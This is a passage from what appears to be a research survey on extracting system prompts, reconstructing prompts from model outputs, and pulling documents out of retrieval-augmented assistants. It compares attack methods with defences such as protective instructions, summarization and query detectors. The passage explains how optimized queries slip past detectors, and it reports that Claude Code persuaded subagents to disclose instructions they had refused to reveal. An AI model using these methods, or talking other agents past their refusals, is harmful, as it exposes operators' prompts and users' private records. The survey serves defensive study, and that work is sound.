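Nie and colleagues tested LeakAgent on 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store, using queries trained on GPT-4o. Researchers outside the team judged whether each recovered prompt was related to its application. All 12 passed, but the standard was lenient because a plausible invented prompt would have passed too.

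By January 2026, an agent could carry out the whole attack, choosing an approach, judging the reply and deciding what to try next. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own instructions, and it disclosed them, almost 7,000 tokens in all. Its subagents, the helper models it delegates tasks to, refused to disclose theirs until Claude Code persuaded them. The researchers then built a general agent, JustAsk, and ran it against 41 commercial models. They report that it succeeded on all of them, 33 with a single request and 8 after a longer conversation. It needed an average of 4.8 turns for models with unpublished weights and 2.4 for those with published weights.

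The claim of complete success is much too strong. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave sufficiently similar answers. By their own grading, only one recovered prompt (2%) was verbatim. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A model could produce that much from its training alone. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, which is hard to explain if they were copying instructions from the right one. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers, where some models may have had no hidden system prompt.

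Cases where the original prompt is known are more informative. The prompt that JustAsk extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI published. A controlled test on four leading models of the time used known prompts with no protective instruction. Scores ranged from 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.79 for Grok, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in between. At these scores, the attacker has learned much of what the prompt is about, but not necessarily its wording.

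Two teams have also compared PLeak with hand-written queries on models newer than those in PLeak's own tests. The teams used different measures, so the scores are comparable within a row but not between teams.

| Target | Hand-written | PLeak | Newer method | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.569 | 0.084 | 0.718 (LeakAgent) | Nie and colleagues |
| 12 GPT Store applications | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 (LeakAgent) | Nie and colleagues |
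| DeepSeek V3 | 0.950 | 0.766 | 0.752 (JustAsk) | Zheng and colleagues |
| Gemini Flash | 0.941 | 0.551 | 0.812 (JustAsk) | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.756 (JustAsk) | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 0.701 | 0.454 | 0.727 (JustAsk) | Zheng and colleagues |

Hand-written queries beat PLeak on every target, the opposite of the result on Poe. On Llama 3.1 8B, PLeak nearly failed even though its search could use the target's own weights. Researchers may not get the best out of a competing method, but two separate teams found that hand-written queries did better than PLeak.

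Among the newer methods, LeakAgent clearly outperformed hand-written queries in its own paper's tests. In a test with a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and three attempts per method, JustAsk did worse than the hand-written collection on two models, tied with it on one and did slightly better on GPT-4o.

JustAsk adapts to the model's replies, which helps only once there are enough replies to learn from. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that simply asked for the prompt scored 0.801 within three attempts, better than JustAsk's 0.756. With ten attempts, JustAsk's score rose to 0.889, while the simple agent's stayed at 0.801.

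### Longer prompts and less visible output

Most prompts in these studies are short by the standards of current products. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest, about 100 tokens long, only assign the model a role. The next three levels add output formats or tools (about 250 tokens), multi-step logic (500) and protective instructions (600). The fifth consists of real production prompts, some over 4,000 tokens long.

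An existing attack recovered less of the prompts as they grew more complex, on all five similarity measures that Li and colleagues used. Length alone may not explain the decline, because the longer prompts also had more structure and protective text. Long prompts can still be extracted, since some of the production prompts in the study came from public collections of prompts that somebody had already extracted from working products.

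The same attack also weakened when less of the output was visible. Many agents show the user only a final answer or an action, such as a click on a button, and hide the model's reasoning and tool calls. Li and colleagues simulated this by having the model write its reasoning, tool calls and answer in separate parts and returning only the answer. The recovered text was then less similar to the original prompt, and the drop was largest when they compared the two sentence by sentence.

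They then built a search for these conditions, called ExtraHerO, which needs only black-box access. It starts from a general outline of what system prompts contain, compares the replies with that outline, and has a language model write the next query to fill the gaps. With GPT-4o as the target, the recovered prompts had an average semantic similarity of 0.75 to the originals, compared with 0.63 for the best of five earlier methods. ExtraHerO still missed most of the prompts' key terms, such as the names of tools and rules, recovering 31% of them compared with 20% for the best earlier method.

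Li and colleagues also tested how useful the recovered prompts were. A copy of the service built from ExtraHerO's version behaved only 2.3% more like the original than a copy built by earlier methods. In a follow-up prompt injection attack, ExtraHerO's prompts gave a success rate of 77%, compared with 71% for the best earlier method and 13% with no recovered prompt. The attacks with and without a recovered prompt also used differently worded instructions, which probably explains much of the increase from 13%. Prompts from one earlier method still gave a 41% success rate, even though that method had recovered almost none of the key terms.

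The gains were larger on six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a desktop computer, all running on GPT-4o. Semantic similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.87, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 for the best earlier method on each agent. Gains averaged 12.2% in similarity, 34.3% in how closely a copy behaved like the original, and 30.5% in the success of the follow-up attack.

Results for individual agents varied widely around these averages. ExtraHerO recovered 77% of the key terms from one phone agent and only 4% from SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions. Most earlier methods recovered no key terms from most agents.

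Adding a single instruction against disclosure removed much of ExtraHerO's advantage. In that test on chatbots, the share of key terms it recovered fell from 50% to 15%, level with the best hand-written method. Semantic similarity fell much less, from 0.81 to 0.73, so the queries still recovered the general content. Li and colleagues did not design the search to overcome defences, and a version designed for that might do better.

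### When a search adds anything

For many applications, a plain request already extracts the system prompt, so searching for an optimized query is unnecessary. A search is more useful when the model has learned to refuse familiar requests, as the results for GPT-4o-mini suggest, or when the application shows little of the model's output. It may also recover more of the prompt's exact wording, although most of the evidence for that comes from old models.

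Optimized queries have the clearest advantage over hand-written ones when an application screens incoming queries for known attacks. When Nie and colleagues screened queries to the 12 GPT Store applications with PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, hand-written queries fell from nine successes to none, while LeakAgent still succeeded on all 12. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that an off-the-shelf detector caught about 95% of hand-written queries but only about 35% of LeakAgent's. Detectors learn from published attacks, so they can miss new wording produced by a search.

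Hand-written queries can therefore show within minutes that a prompt isn't secret. If they all fail, that is only weak evidence that the prompt is well protected, because the defence may recognize those particular queries. A failed search for optimized queries is also weak evidence. PLeak's poor score on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would have badly misled anyone predicting how well LeakAgent could do on the same model.

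None of these rates applies directly to a product launched today. GPT-4o, the main target in several of the studies, came out in 2024, and even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 now have successors.

The resources needed for a search will not deter a serious competitor. PLeak took about two hours on one data-centre graphics processor to generate its queries for a seven-billion-parameter model, and LeakAgent took four to six hours for training and testing together. JustAsk used at most 20 attempts on each of its 41 models, few enough to pass for an afternoon's ordinary use.

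## Reconstructing a prompt from ordinary answers

A model that never repeats its system prompt still follows it, and its answers show the effects. If the clinic's assistant gives the emergency number whenever a patient mentions chest pain, the patient can guess that the prompt contains that instruction. Inversion methods automate this guessing. Some of them need only answers to ordinary questions, so refusals and filters for suspicious queries do little against them.

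### Wording, function or a match

Someone studying a model's answers may want to recover the wording of the prompt, write another prompt that works the same way, or confirm that a service is using a prompt they already have. Recovering the wording is usually the hardest, because many prompts lead to the same answers. *PTP* (2026), an inversion method, defines its task as finding any prompt that could have produced the observed response. A rival could use such a prompt, but it might differ a good deal from what the operator wrote.

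Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar function either. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt instructing an agent to read the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarize them. On the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L, a version instructing the agent to refuse all of this scored 84 out of 100, while a paraphrase of the original scored 27. BERTScore, which is meant to capture meaning, was also higher for the refusing version, at 97 to 87. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers measured.

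### Inversion from next-token probabilities

Some services give developers a few of the model's next-token probabilities along with the text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the prompt can be reconstructed from the probabilities of every token in the model's vocabulary at a single position.

In one experiment, researchers replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages. Later in the passages, the model's main predictions could be almost unchanged, but the exact probabilities still differed, mostly among tokens the model would hardly ever choose. The list of next-token probabilities therefore contains traces of much earlier text.

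The team then trained an inverter, a small language model that takes the 32,000 probabilities and writes the prompt. The training data came from a collection of 2.3 million prompts, with inputs of up to 64 tokens. The inverter exactly recovered 27% of the collection's held-out prompts from Llama-2 7B and 23% from its chat version. It had difficulty with names, and turned a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A similar inverter that received one text answer instead of the probabilities recovered no prompts exactly.

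Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities at up to 64 successive positions, because some details of a prompt affect only the later part of an answer. They could afford this because each list contains less information than its length suggests. The model first computes an internal state h of D numbers, then combines it with a fixed vector wᵢ for each token i:

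pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / ∑ⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities cancels the denominator:

log pᵢ − log pₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ) · h

Each such difference is a linear equation in the D unknown numbers of h, so about D well-chosen differences contain as much information as the whole list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an estimate of D suggests that this reduces the number of probabilities needed per position from 100,277 to about 4,600.

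With this method, exact recovery on the chat version of Llama 2 rose to 51%. It was 24% with only one position, so most of the gain came from the additional positions. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was more resistant. An inverter trained on 16 positions and tested on 32 recovered 33% of prompts from Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 45% from Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's more thorough training in safety and instruction-following explains the difference.

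System prompts were much harder to recover. On two collections of system prompts, the recovered text scored 38 and 34 out of 100 for token overlap, compared with 89 for the held-out prompts. Adapting the inverter with 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44.

Limiting the probabilities that a service exposes reduces the risk, but only if developers can't recover the hidden ones. Morris and colleagues found that reconstruction was poor until the inverter had almost the whole list, so the top five probabilities alone would be of little use. However, many services let developers raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. With enough queries, a developer can use it to work out the probabilities that the service does not show. Removing the setting prevents this, according to Nazir and colleagues. They noted in June 2025 that some providers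 had deprecated it but that it had not disappeared. An ordinary chat window offers neither the probabilities nor the setting, so the risk is greater for an operator who gives outside developers a programming interface to an application with a hidden prompt.

### Inversion from text alone

Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and always choose the most probable token. That would make repeated answers to the same input identical, but it does little to protect a system prompt, because a user can still get varied answers by asking different questions.

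Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, built an inverter called output2prompt that reads only text. Where the hidden text was a user's whole prompt, they ran the prompt 64 times and gave the inverter all the answers, which differed slightly because the model chose its tokens partly at random. Although they trained the inverter on only 30,000 prompts, it recovered 21% of the hidden prompts exactly from Llama-2 Chat. Using 256 answers instead of 64 hardly helped.

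Nazir and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama 2 Chat. The inverters had been trained on prompts like those in the first column of results, but not on prompts from the other two collections.

| Method | Input to the inverter | Held-out prompts, exact | Coding requests, exact | Other human-written requests, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities at one position | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
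| output2prompt | 64 text answers | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at 64 positions | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Someone trying to recover the prompt behind a published answer may have only that answer, while a user of an application can collect many. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) accounts for this difference in its assumptions about attackers. Researchers have also reduced the number of answers needed. The method in *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) uses five and needs no trained inverter.

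For system prompts, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov asked the model four harmless questions about the assistant and got 64 short statements in reply. They trained the inverter on 25,000 prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote from the names and descriptions of GPT Store applications. On other prompts of this kind, the recovered and original texts had an average semantic similarity of 0.98. The inverter also reached at least 0.97 on answers from four models it had not trained on, so an attacker can train the inverter without querying the target model.

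Results for 29 real GPT Store prompts were weaker. BLEU, a measure of shared short phrases, fell from 37 to 6 out of 100, and GPT-4o judged that 19 of the 29 recovered prompts were likely to produce outputs similar to the original's. Semantic similarity was 0.90, but poor guesses can also score high on this measure. In Morris and colleagues' tests, which used the same embedding model, GPT-3.5's guesses scored 0.78 even though they shared few words with the true prompt and never matched it exactly. Nazir and colleagues left out semantic similarity because its scores tend to be very high.

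An inverter can only recover the parts of a prompt that affect the answers it is given. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a prompt that makes an assistant act as a historian until the user types a keyword, and then as a technology forecaster. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian instructions. Likewise, it could not recover the clinic's booking key from answers about opening hours, although a direct request for the prompt might still expose it.

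### Making a copy that works the same

Prompt marketplaces such as PromptBase usually show buyers one example input and its output. In *PRSA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to write a working copy of a prompt from that single pair.

A language model can draft a prompt from the example, but the draft tends to miss features such as tone and structure, and to include details specific to the example. Given an advertisement for a mobile phone, GPT-3.5 drafted a prompt for advertising mobile phones, though the original worked for any product. PRSA uses about 50 public prompts in the same category to learn which features such drafts usually miss. It then removes words closely related to the example's input, so that the reconstructed prompt also works for other inputs.

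The researchers bought 360 prompts in 18 categories, half written for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4. They ran each original and its copy three times on each of two test inputs, and compared the outputs in meaning, grammar and structure. They adjusted the scores for how much the original's outputs varied. A copy had to pass the threshold on each of the three measures.

PRSA succeeded on 57 of the 180 GPT-3.5 prompts (31.7%) and 83 of the 180 GPT-4 prompts (46.1%). The best earlier methods reached 8.3% and 17.8%, respectively. Output2prompt, one of those methods, used a single answer instead of the 64 it was designed for. Each successful copy cost about 1% to 2% of the average purchase price for GPT-3.5 prompts and about 12% for GPT-4 prompts.

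The team also tested 100 popular GPT Store applications whose developers claimed to use protective instructions. By the same standard, PRSA succeeded on 52, output2prompt on 39 and PLeak, the direct extraction method, on 31. PLeak's results were either excellent or very poor.

With only two test inputs, a copy could pass while lacking a rule that matters in one conversation out of a hundred. However, PRSA did uncover a hidden feature in Math, an application with more than a million conversations. Typing 4 in calculator mode starts a story told in text pictures. Math's developers confirmed the recovered prompt. With interactive applications, an attacker using PRSA can also ask for a description of the application, which may have revealed the feature.

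Yang, Li and colleagues explain their results in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(P; Y) = H(P) − H(P | Y)

The mutual information between a prompt P and an output Y is H(P) − H(P | Y), where H(P) is the uncertainty about the prompt before anyone sees the output and H(P | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Successful copies tended to come from outputs with higher mutual information. A prompt that gives every answer an elaborate style is therefore easier to copy than one that simply asks for correct answers. Developers who sell such a style make the prompt easier to copy each time they publish a sample to attract customers.

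### What the injectivity theorem proves

A theorem from 2025 might seem to imply that anyone can recover any prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard language models almost surely give different internal states for different prompts. A function with this property is called injective. For any two prompts s and s′ within the model's length limit,

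s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and r for the internal state at the last token, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of starting weights.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the weights. The model's components are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the exceptional set. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, preserves this property because its steps can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but cannot flatten a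 region that has volume into a set that has none.

The theorem does not cover the coarse rounding of weights that many deployed models use. However, the researchers found no two identical states in about five billion comparisons per model, or in further tests with rounded weights.

Nikolaou and colleagues also used the result to build an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the states at every position in one layer. It finds the first token that reproduces the first state, then the second token, and so on. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm has to run the model and needs all those internal states, which a chat user does not receive. Exact recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method for future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses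 a more practical definition, under which a model is invertible if someone can find a way to invert it.

Short text answers contain far less information. The model reduces its state to a single token at each step, and different states can give the same token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁹⁷ possible prompts of 97 tokens but only 32,000²⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, huge numbers of prompts must share an answer. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but sensible prompts can share answers too. If one prompt gives the clinic's hours as eight to five and another gives them as eight to six, the assistant will say "eight" with either prompt when a patient asks when the clinic opens. A question about closing time would distinguish the two prompts, but the theorem does not guarantee that such a question exists for every pair.

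The result matters more to operators who store internal states to save computation or who pass them between machines. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that these states need the same protection as the text. Stored embeddings raise a separate problem because an inverter for them works from a different kind of output than next-token probabilities (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*).

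### Checking a suspected copy

A developer who suspects a rival of copying a prompt already has the text and only needs to compare behaviour. Suppose the developer sends questions q₁ to qₙ to the rival's service and gets answers y₁ to yₙ. If the developer can compute probabilities with the same model, the evidence for the suspected prompt p over an alternative p′ is

∑ᵢ log [ Pr(yᵢ | p ⊕ qᵢ) / Pr(yᵢ | p′ ⊕ qᵢ) ]

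where ⊕ again joins two texts. A positive total favours p. If the rival does use p, the total tends to grow with each question that the two prompts would lead the model to answer differently. Without access to probabilities, the developer can generate answers with p and test whether they differ statistically from the rival's.

If the alternative prompt p′ is generic, a high total may show only that both products do the same job. Prompts that other people wrote independently for that job are a much fairer comparison. The developer also has to know which model the rival uses, because another model would answer differently even with an identical prompt. An attacker could use the same comparison to check whether a prompt from a public collection is still in use.

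A copy that reproduces the function in new words is harder to identify. Yang, Li and colleagues watermarked prompts in six categories with triggers meant to leave a statistical mark on the outputs, then copied the prompts with PRSA. They tested only the successful copies. Under their rule, a p-value of 0.05 or more indicated the watermark, and a lower one meant that the outputs differed too much from those expected. The average p-value was about 0.013 or lower in every category, so the test did not detect the copying in any of them. The rule could also produce false accusations, since a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, which can happen when the developer collects too few answers.

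## Extracting retrieved documents

The clinic's system prompt is in the context of every request, but its policy documents are not, so anyone who wants the documents must get the search to fetch them before the model can repeat them.

### Fetching and repeating

For each question, the search usually returns the k closest passages, often three to ten. Only these passages can leak in the reply, and only if the model reproduces them.

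Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured these two conditions separately for six published attacks, with 200 queries per attack. They found that

leakage ≈ retrieval rate × reproduction rate

The retrieval rate is the number of different passages fetched divided by the maximum number that 200 queries could fetch. The reproduction rate is the share of queries for which the model repeated most of at least one fetched passage.

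One of the six attacks comes from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), which uses an openly available language model to choose queries that maximize the estimated share of the store recovered. On a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, the attack's retrieval rate was 86% when the answering model was GPT-5.1 and 75% when it was DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.1 reproduced passages for 99% of the queries, and DeepSeek-V3 for only 12%. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives 85% and 9%, close to the measured leakage of 83% and 7%. DeepSeek-V3 was still vulnerable to another attack, which reached 64% leakage on the same emails.

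Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more (r = 0.58). Some applications have a language model rewrite each question in several ways to improve the search. This rewriting raised the retrieval rate and helped the weakest attacks most, so an operator who adds it to get better answers may also expose more of the stored documents.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a document store that someone recovers over many queries. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, define it as

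coverage = |D(q₁) ∪ D(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D(q_B)| / |D|

where D is the whole store, D(q) the set of documents fetched for query q, and B the number of queries. The union counts a document once even if twenty queries fetch it. This definition counts what the search fetched, so it gives an upper limit on what the answers contained.

If each query retrieves k documents, B queries can extract at most kB/|D| of a store of |D| documents. With three documents per query, 200 queries can reach at most 600 documents, which is 60% of a store of 1,000 but 0.6% of a store of 100,000. Coverage is lower when queries retrieve the same documents again. If each query fetched three documents at random from a store of 1,000, the expected coverage would be 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%, after 200 queries and about 95% after 1,000. Real searches are less even, because some documents match many questions and others almost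 none.

An efficient attacker would always ask the question expected to return the most new documents, given everything fetched so far. Yao and colleagues prove that this policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected coverage of the best possible strategy. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question never adds more new documents, on average, when asked later than it would have added earlier. An outsider can't follow the policy exactly because computing the expected gain requires access to the document store. The theorem is a standard for judging practical methods and does not guarantee that any of them succeeds.

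### The early result

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), Qi, Zhang and colleagues first built retrieval systems from open models and 1,165 new Wikipedia articles, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They asked each model to repeat the retrieved text. The replies' ROUGE-L scores ranged from 46 out of 100 for the weakest model to 99 for the strongest. The search text came from 230 old questions that had little to do with the new articles, but this hardly affected the extraction because a search with no minimum similarity always returns something.

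In a test of 25 custom assistants from OpenAI's GPT Store, in fields such as law, finance and medicine, all leaked text from their uploaded files. Seventeen did so on the first query and the rest on the second, at an average of about 750 words per query.

With 100 queries, researchers recovered 41.73% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter novel from one assistant and 3.22% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection from another. They extracted more text from the Wikipedia collection, about 50,000 words compared with about 32,000 from the novel. A recovery percentage means little without the size of the store and the number of queries. The novel's figure is also less certain, because the model had probably been trained on the book and could have reproduced some of it without retrieving it.

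### Six attacks and four defences

The 2026 KDD paper *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, contains the broadest comparison of defences. The comparison covers four collections: patient-doctor conversations from HealthCareMagic, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon encyclopedia entries. The retrievers were three embedding models of different sizes (MiniLM, GTE-base and BGE-large). The answering models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all now several generations old.

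Five of the six attacks explicitly tell the model to repeat what it was given, but they differ in how they steer the search for documents. Three use random tokens, random sentences, or text matched to randomly chosen embeddings. DGEA looks for text whose embedding is far from everything it has already recovered. CopyBreak has a language model alternate between new subjects and likely continuations of recovered passages. The sixth attack, IKEA, never tells the model to repeat anything and only asks questions like those of an ordinary user.

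The main score is the number of different documents that the model reproduced closely, divided by the total number of documents the searches returned. With 200 queries and three documents for each, that total is 600, so DGEA's 58.2% on the medical conversations represents about 349 documents. The score doesn't measure how much of the whole collection was extracted, since 349 documents could be most of a small clinic's files or a tiny part of a hospital's.

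| Collection | Attack | No defence | Protective instruction | Summarization | Similarity threshold | Query blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Random embeddings | 41.0% | 28.7% | 10.8% | 7.7% | 0% |
| | DGEA | 58.2% | 42.7% | 12.8% | 4.7% | 0% |
| | CopyBreak | 22.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 16.2% | 0% |
| Enron emails | Random embeddings | 77.3% | 31.0% | 12.2% | 57.0% | 0% |
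| | DGEA | 86.7% | 30.7% | 12.3% | 67.2% | 0% |
| | CopyBreak | 32.3% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Harry Potter | Random embeddings | 60.5% | 57.0% | 42.7% | 49.8% | 0% |
| | DGEA | 61.8% | 57.0% | 46.3% | 21.0% | 0% |
| | CopyBreak | 29.0% | 35.3% | 23.2% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Pokémon | Random embeddings | 45.0% | 32.0% | 30.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | DGEA | 33.0% | 33.7% | 31.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| | CopyBreak | 22.2% | 20.0% | 20.5% | 11.8% | 0% |

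Without a defence, random tokens scored 14.7% to 26.0%, and random sentences scored 4.0% to 12.7%. Query blocking reduced both to zero as well.

In the undefended systems, the models copied nearly all the text that these five attacks retrieved, so the differences in the third column come almost entirely from the search. DGEA's high scores depend on the attacker using the same embedding model as the target. When Qi, Sahu and colleagues gave the attacker and the target different models, DGEA's retrieval rate dropped sharply, while those of CopyBreak and IKEA hardly changed. In LeakDojo's tests on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, DGEA leaked only 5% to 17%. An attacker who knows nothing about the clinic's search component would probably do better with one of the other methods.

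IKEA's scores were low throughout, but the defences did little to reduce them in absolute terms. On the medical conversations it scored 8.8% without a defence, 9.2% with query blocking, 8.5% with summarization, 4.0% with the threshold and 3.0% with the protective instruction. On the Enron emails it scored between 6.2% and 11.5% under the four defences.

### What the defences cost honest users

A similarity threshold discards any document whose embedding is too far from the question's, even if it is among the k closest. This removes much of what random or computed search text retrieves. It worked well on the medical conversations but poorly on the emails, where DGEA still scored 67.2%. It also discards documents that honest users need. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that ordinary searches began to get worse at a threshold of 0.3 and were much worse at 0.5. They consider 0.3 a good compromise,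 but on the medical conversations the similarity scores for CopyBreak and IKEA clustered around 0.4. A threshold high enough to stop those two would also leave many patients without an answer. These numbers do not apply to other embedding models, which may give quite different scores for the same texts.

The protective instruction, placed in the system prompt, tells the model not to reveal sensitive or raw text from the documents. It cut DGEA's score on the Enron emails from 86.7% to 30.7% but had no effect on the Pokémon entries, possibly because models don't treat public entertainment text as sensitive. In 2024, Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested a single sentence forbidding repetition, which reduced the share of text recovered from a Llama 3 system only from 88.9% to 87.6%. The newer instruction is longer and far more restrictive. It also tells the model to rely on its general knowledge and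 not to state details found only in the documents, which would keep it from telling a patient the clinic's cancellation fee. The models still answered most of IKEA's questions, so they apparently did not follow the instruction to the letter.

Summarization has the model answer in its own words, as briefly as the question allows, and report that nothing is relevant if the documents don't fit the question. It worked best of the defences that let the attack queries reach the model, at least for private text. In a test on Vietnamese medical questions, it reduced word-for-word overlap from 99% to 13% for DGEA. It did little for the Pokémon entries, probably because summarizing one short sentence barely changes it. LeakDojo tested a separate summarizer that condensed the documents before they reached the model. Leakage fell, but the answers also became less faithful to the documents. Someone checking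 an insurance exclusion or a drug dose may need the original wording.

Query blocking uses another language model to judge each question before the search runs. The zeros in the table don't show that it stops every attack, because all five attacks ask openly for the text. LeakDojo's detector similarly reduced leakage from most existing attacks to below 1% on a collection of financial questions. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues replaced the open request with one that looked harmless, three of the attacks leaked 48% to 60% with the detector still running. A second filter, which blocked replies too similar to the fetched documents, reduced this to between 21% and 27%.

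In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) also tested systems that screened both questions and answers. Their method, which optimizes queries with only black-box access, recovered up to 96.9% of an undefended store within a fixed number of queries. On four of the five screened systems, it was the most effective attack tested and recovered between 50.7% and 96.3%. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) describes a client test in which a guardrail on questions likewise failed to protect the answers.

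Blocking also has drawbacks for honest users. The benchmark's detector has instructions to reject any request to copy or summarize the retrieved context, so it could block a nurse's reasonable request for a summary of the whole infection policy. Detection also adds an extra model call for each question.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes CanaryRAG, which places marker tokens in the retrieved documents and uses them to detect extraction as the system generates an answer. It reduced extraction more than earlier defences did, with a negligible effect on ordinary tasks and speed. Its stated aim is to prevent someone from reconstructing a large part of the document store, and it does not guarantee protection for individual facts or records.

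### Questions that look honest

A detector can recognize a request to repeat the context because few customers make one. Extraction is much harder to detect when it uses ordinary questions such as "How long should I fast before a blood test?" A patient and a competitor could ask this in the same words, and both would be entitled to the answer. If a clinic has 300 policies written for patients, someone could learn most of them by asking about each in turn, and a reasonable filter should not reject any of the questions.

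Yao and colleagues automated this kind of questioning. Their program, RAGCrawler, records what the answers have revealed and directs its next question at the gaps. It needs only a rough idea of the subject, which a product's description usually provides. In tests on four collections and four answering models, its questions covered an average of 66.8% of a collection within 1,000 queries, and 84.4% in the best case. The researchers then built a copy of the service from the recovered material. The copy's answers scored up to 0.699 in similarity to the original's, so it was useful but far from identical.

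The answers to such questions are mostly paraphrases. In the benchmark, IKEA's answers shared only about 11% of their wording with the fetched medical conversations and emails, compared with more than 90% for the explicit attacks. This might somewhat reassure a publisher worried about verbatim copies of a textbook, but not the clinic, because a paraphrased diagnosis is just as private. IKEA's low scores on the main measure may therefore understate the harm from exposing personal records.

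A collector's questions differ from an ordinary user's when taken as a series: there are more of them, they cover more subjects and they return to a subject less often. An operator can monitor these patterns and limit the number of queries. A limit of 50 questions a day would spread RAGCrawler's 1,000 queries over 20 days. But a new employee learning the job may also ask many questions on many subjects, and a patient collector can stay under any limit that employee would tolerate.

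### Extraction or permitted use

Whether a series of questions counts as extraction depends on what the person asking was allowed to have. The clinic's patient leaflets are public, so recovering all of them harms nobody. A doctor is allowed to look up any page of the clinic's licensed medical reference, but the licence may forbid copying the whole book. If it does, it makes sense to measure and limit how much of the book a person has retrieved.

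Coverage is a nearly useless measure for patient notes, because leaking one stranger's note out of 100,000 is a serious breach but a coverage of only 0.001%. Such a leak may also happen without an attack. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers an ordinary question about the side effects of radiation therapy with identifiable details from a patient's confidential file. A filter on questions could not have prevented this, because the question was harmless, but a permission check before the search would have kept the file out of the context.

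In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that try to extract as much of a document store as possible from attacks that target a particular document or fact. Targeted attacks include membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a document tries to find out whether the store contains it. If the store belonged to an addiction clinic, confirming that it held a named person's record would expose that person as a patient, even if no text leaked. Tran and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. Deleting the original file therefore doesn't protect its contents if the search can still find a copy or index entry.

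The same techniques have legitimate uses. Qi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that copyright owners could question an assistant about their own works to check whether its operator had added them to the document store, though the operator might consider this extraction rather than an audit. Terms of service can state which uses are allowed and give the operator grounds to act even when the questions look innocent. They don't make documents harder to fetch, so a store that mixes leaflets, licensed books and patient notes needs a separate rule for each.

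## Exposure of other users' context

An assistant can repeat another person's text only if that text has reached the model, no matter how much an attacker optimizes the query. This can happen when the application places the text in the context, an agent saves it in a memory that several users share, or a developer trains the model on it.

Suppose d is everything one patient has ever told the clinic's assistant, c is the context of a stranger's request, and θ stands for the model's weights. The stranger's reply y has probability Pr(y | c; θ). If c and θ would be the same whatever the patient had written, then for any two versions d and d′

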